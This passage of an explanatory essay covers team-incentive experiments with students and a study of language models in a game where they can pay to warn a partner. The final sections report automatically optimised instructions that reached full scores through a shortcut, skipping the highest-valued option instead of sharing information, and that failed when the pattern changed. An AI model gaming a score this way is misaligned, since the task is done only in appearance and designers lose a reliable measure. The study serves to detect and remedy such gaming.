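The target resembled a harsh form of Holmström's group bonus. Even if all six students chose 75, they would miss it half the time by chance. Each would spend 56.25 points for a 50% chance of receiving a little under 120, an average gain of only about 3.5. If one student cut back by 40, the group would have almost no chance of reaching the target, so a student who doubted the others was wise to stop working.

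Competition between teams still outperformed the group target when Nalbantian and Schotter tried an easier target of 240 and, in a separate test, when they removed luck.

Competition between teams needs no outsider, because the 360 points only move from one team to the other. A student who works harder also improves the team's chance of winning, which makes up for having to share the output. However, the students could not help or sabotage the other team, and Nalbantian and Schotter acknowledge that such competition can backfire in a firm whose teams depend on one another.

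Under the inspection scheme, each student received 112.5 points, or 18.75 if an inspection found that they had chosen an effort below 75. With a 70 per cent chance of inspection, a student who worked was left with 56 points, while one who did nothing got 47 on average. With a 30 per cent chance, doing nothing earned 84 on average. Only 30 students took part in this comparison. Their median effort was close to what the theory predicted, except that it was above zero in some rounds among those who began with the 30 per cent chance.

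Most groups played 25 rounds under one scheme and then 25 under another, and the first affected the second. Groups whose average effort was below 10 at the end of equal sharing began the next scheme with effort about 19 lower than groups whose average had been between 30 and 40. But groups that moved to equal sharing free rode whatever they had done before. An employer who replaces a failing team reward may therefore get less from the new scheme than one who used that scheme from the start.

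### Members of unequal ability

These students all had the same costs and were equally productive. Dutcher, Oexl and colleagues (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams?*, assigned high or low ability to 264 people in Innsbruck, who worked in teams of four. A unit of effort added 2 to output on a high-ability member's task and 1 on a low-ability member's. Members could work on their own task, help any colleague with theirs, or sabotage it. A unit of help added as much output as a unit of the recipient's own effort, and cost the helper the same.

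At first, members simply shared the output equally. In teams with two members of each ability, they made these choices on average:

| | Equilibrium | Observed | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ability member's own task | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| High-ability member's own task | 20 | 37 | 78 |
| Low-ability member's help to each high-ability colleague | 20 | 17 | 78 |
| High-ability member's help to each low-ability colleague | 10 | 10 | 39 |

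Members earned the same for output on anyone's task. Even so, both low- and high-ability members put about twice the predicted effort into their own tasks, while giving roughly the predicted amount of help. If low-ability members had moved a little effort to a high-ability colleague's task, that effort would have added twice as much to output and to their own pay. They may not have noticed this, or may have cared about their own results for reasons other than money.

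The experimenters then added a bonus of 100 or 500 for one member of the team, with each member's chance of winning equal to their share of the team's output. In theory, the bonus makes members work harder but help each other less, and the effects on output cancel out.

| High-ability members in the team | Predicted output | No bonus | Bonus of 100 | Bonus of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 197 | 144 | 187 |
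| 1 | 273 | 285 | 201 | 221 |
| 2 | 391 | 468 | 364 | 414 |
| 3 | 508 | 466 | 410 | 394 |
| 4 | 625 | 605 | 483 | 578 |

Neither bonus raised output, though both would have cost an employer money. The smaller bonus clearly lowered output in teams with at least two high-ability members. In teams with none, it raised average effort from 24 to 33 but cut the help given to each colleague from 8 to less than 1. The larger bonus raised effort to 58 and led to some sabotage, though only a quarter as much as predicted.

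Every team began without a bonus, so some of the decline may have occurred because cooperation usually fades over time. That fading wouldn't explain why the smaller bonus generally did worse than the larger one, since half the teams had the larger one first. A modest individual bonus seems to have undermined the team reward, the reverse of the case in Itoh's model, where a token team bonus could undermine a system of individual rewards.

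Dutcher and colleagues also used their results to compare ways of dividing four high-ability and four low-ability people into two teams. In theory, every division produces 781. Without a bonus, two evenly mixed teams produced 937, separate high-ability and low-ability teams produced 803, and teams with three and one high-ability members produced 751. The evenly mixed teams' advantage over the three-and-one split was clear, but their advantage over separate teams could have been due to chance.

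### Who chooses to work with whom

Mixed teams are of little use to an employer if people won't form them. Foucart, Tan and Zhao (2025), in *Endogenous Formation of Optimal Teams*, assigned students in Singapore high or low ability, then let groups with two of each type split into pairs. Each student then received a random score, up to 100 for high ability and up to 40 for low. A pair's output was the higher of its two scores, so a second high-ability member added little. Two mixed pairs would produce an average total of about 105, against about 93 for two pairs matched by ability.

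Winning a prize paid a student the total output of both pairs. From the rules of the game, one can work out what each student could expect on average:

| Average points | High with high | High with low | Low with low | Low with high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for the better pair | 89 | 53 | 4 | 53 |
| Prize for the better member of each pair | 47 | 89 | 47 | 16 |
| An even chance of either prize | 68 | 71 | 25 | 34 |

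When the prize goes to the better pair, high-ability students choose each other, which leaves the rest to pair among themselves. Low-ability students choose each other when the prize goes to the better member of each pair, because they fear losing to a stronger partner. When the two prizes are equally likely, both types prefer a mixed pair.

In the second of two experiments, with 96 students, mixed pairs formed 18 per cent of the time under the team prize, 29 per cent under the individual prize, 52 per cent under a combination of the two and 81 per cent under equal sharing. Random assignment would have produced mixed pairs two thirds of the time, more often than the combined prize did. High-ability students gained only about 3 points from choosing correctly under the combined prize, a difference that is easy to overlook. In the first experiment, telling students the expected payoffs raised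 the share of mixed pairs under the combined prize from 67 to 83 per cent.

Equal sharing did well partly because these students couldn't free ride. A random draw determined their scores, and they chose only a partner. The experiment still shows that prizes can separate people by ability, even without the friendships that were at stake on the fruit farm.

### What it means to assign a goal

The participants in these experiments were students working with strangers for modest sums, such as $14 to $15 in New York and 23 euros in Innsbruck. They couldn't agree on a norm or reproach anyone for ignoring it, though Nalbantian and Schotter point out that real colleagues can do both.

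The teams in these experiments produced only points, so no one cared what their team made. The experimenters gave members different abilities and had them compete for prizes, but didn't give them conflicting preferences about what the team produced. They could have paid some members extra for one outcome, as a stand-in for a private goal. Such a payment works only if people want the money more than anything else they care about in the game. Experiments with language models can test a similar assumption.

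### Language models that can pay to help

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned Holmström's problem into a text game. Two models each have a case with several options of known value. One option in each case is unsafe, and only the other model can find out which. A model can either answer its own question, which earns it 0.35, or uncover the unsafe option in its partner's case, at a cost k, and post a warning. The team succeeds if both models then choose their best safe option.

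In the main test, a script played the partner, so that paying always led to success and not paying always led to failure. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the model received a share, α. Since a model that pays also gives up the 0.35, paying is worthwhile for it only if

α > 0.35 + k.

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the model needs a share above 0.45. The team gains from the help at any share, because success is worth 1 and costs 0.45 in total. Holmström's theorem rests on the same comparison, but with a range of effort levels instead of one yes-or-no decision.

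Each model made 3,015 decisions with different costs and shares. The first column below shows the average gap between the predicted share and the share at which the model began to pay more than half the time. The other columns show how often it paid.

| Model | Average gap | Whenever paying meant a private loss | When the loss was only 0.05 | When the gain was 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
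| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | None | 70.2% | 66.9% | 99.3% |
| Fable 5 | None | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

Muse and Fable have no gap because they paid more than half the time at every share. The small gap for Opus is a little misleading because Opus followed its own payoff closely near the threshold but often helped when its private loss was larger.

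The models that helped at a loss had not miscalculated, since all five identified the choice with the higher payoff at least 99.7 per cent of the time when asked separately. Fable's written explanations usually acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice, although such explanations may not show what produced the decision. The word "unsafe" may also have influenced models trained to avoid harm, whereas the instructions in New York used neutral language. The payoffs were only numbers in a prompt, so the test measures how far a model adopts an assigned goal when that goal conflicts with others it may already have.

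### When the partner is another model

Without the script, each model's best choice also depends on what its partner does. At a cost of 0.10 and with equal shares, each model gets 0.55 if both pay and 0.35 if neither does, while a model that pays alone gets −0.10. Both models paying is an equilibrium, and so is neither paying. A model should pay only if its partner is at least 90 per cent likely to pay too.

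At this cost, Sol paid every time and Opus paid 90 per cent of the time. Fable paid only 27 per cent of the time, and its teams never succeeded. A model that almost always helps when a script guarantees the result may therefore help much less when the result depends on another model.

Sol changed in the other direction. Once the cost exceeds 0.15, a model does better by letting its partner pay, but until the cost reaches 0.30, both models do better if both pay than if neither does. Sol still paid 70 per cent of the time at 0.30 and almost never paid at 0.40. This looks more like Sol was comparing what the pair would get if both paid with what they would get if neither did than strictly pursuing its own payoff, as it did in the scripted test.

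Larger groups were harder for some models. In groups of ten, Sol still paid 96 per cent of the time and its teams succeeded 69 per cent of the time, but Opus paid only 15 per cent of the time and its teams never succeeded. All ten members had to choose correctly, so a model should have paid only if it estimated that each of the other nine was about 99 per cent likely to pay. Smaller shares can't be the reason, because success was still worth 0.50 to each model.

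### A pattern that made help unnecessary

Malenfant then used GEPA to raise the score for the whole game. In this automated method, a model reviews its own scored attempts and rewrites its instructions. With the new instructions, Muse's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but it paid in only 0.3 per cent of opportunities, down from 51.1 per cent.

The models had not become better at helping each other. In every case in the original game, the unsafe option had the highest stated value. All three sets of instructions written for Muse contained a rule to skip the option with the highest stated value and take the next best.

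To confirm this, Malenfant kept the instructions fixed and changed the pattern:

| Which option is unsafe | Muse's team success with original instructions | With optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most valuable | 22.2% | 100% |
| Unrelated to value | 89.1% | 12.5% |
| Always the least valuable | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the most valuable option is safe, and a model needs no warning to choose it. The optimised instructions made Muse choose the second-best option, which was also safe but was the wrong choice.

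Opus also reached 100 per cent with each of its three optimised sets of instructions, so the team's score in the original game could not be used to tell them apart. One set had Opus pay every time and kept working when the pattern changed. The other two relied on the shortcut and failed in the same way as Muse's. The shortcut was reasonable in the original game because it saved the cost of finding out, but it becomes a problem when a designer wants members to share information that will still be useful after conditions change.

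### Crediting help for what it changes

Malenfant's remedy, called CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), rewards help according to its marginal contribution, much as a difference reward does. It creates four versions of each pair of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on the stated values can succeed in all four. It then replays each version with the model paying and with it answering its own question instead.

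The value of paying is the difference between the two scores, minus the cost and the lost 0.35. A model earns credit only if it pays in all four versions. The credit equals the smallest of the four differences, or zero if any is negative. If paying raises the score by 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the credit is 0.1. Training first covers finding, passing on and using the information separately, then together.

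With instructions from CREDIT, Muse and Opus always paid, and their teams always succeeded under all three patterns. Smaller models improved less. Gemma 4B paid about 92 per cent of the time, but its teams succeeded only 26 per cent of the time in the original game because it often failed to pass on or use what it had found.

Muse and Opus succeeded under every pattern, but their approach lowered their score in some cases. When the least valuable option is always unsafe, two models can score 1 by answering their own questions and choosing the most valuable option. Muse and Opus scored 0.55 because they kept getting information they didn't need, and each piece reduced their score.
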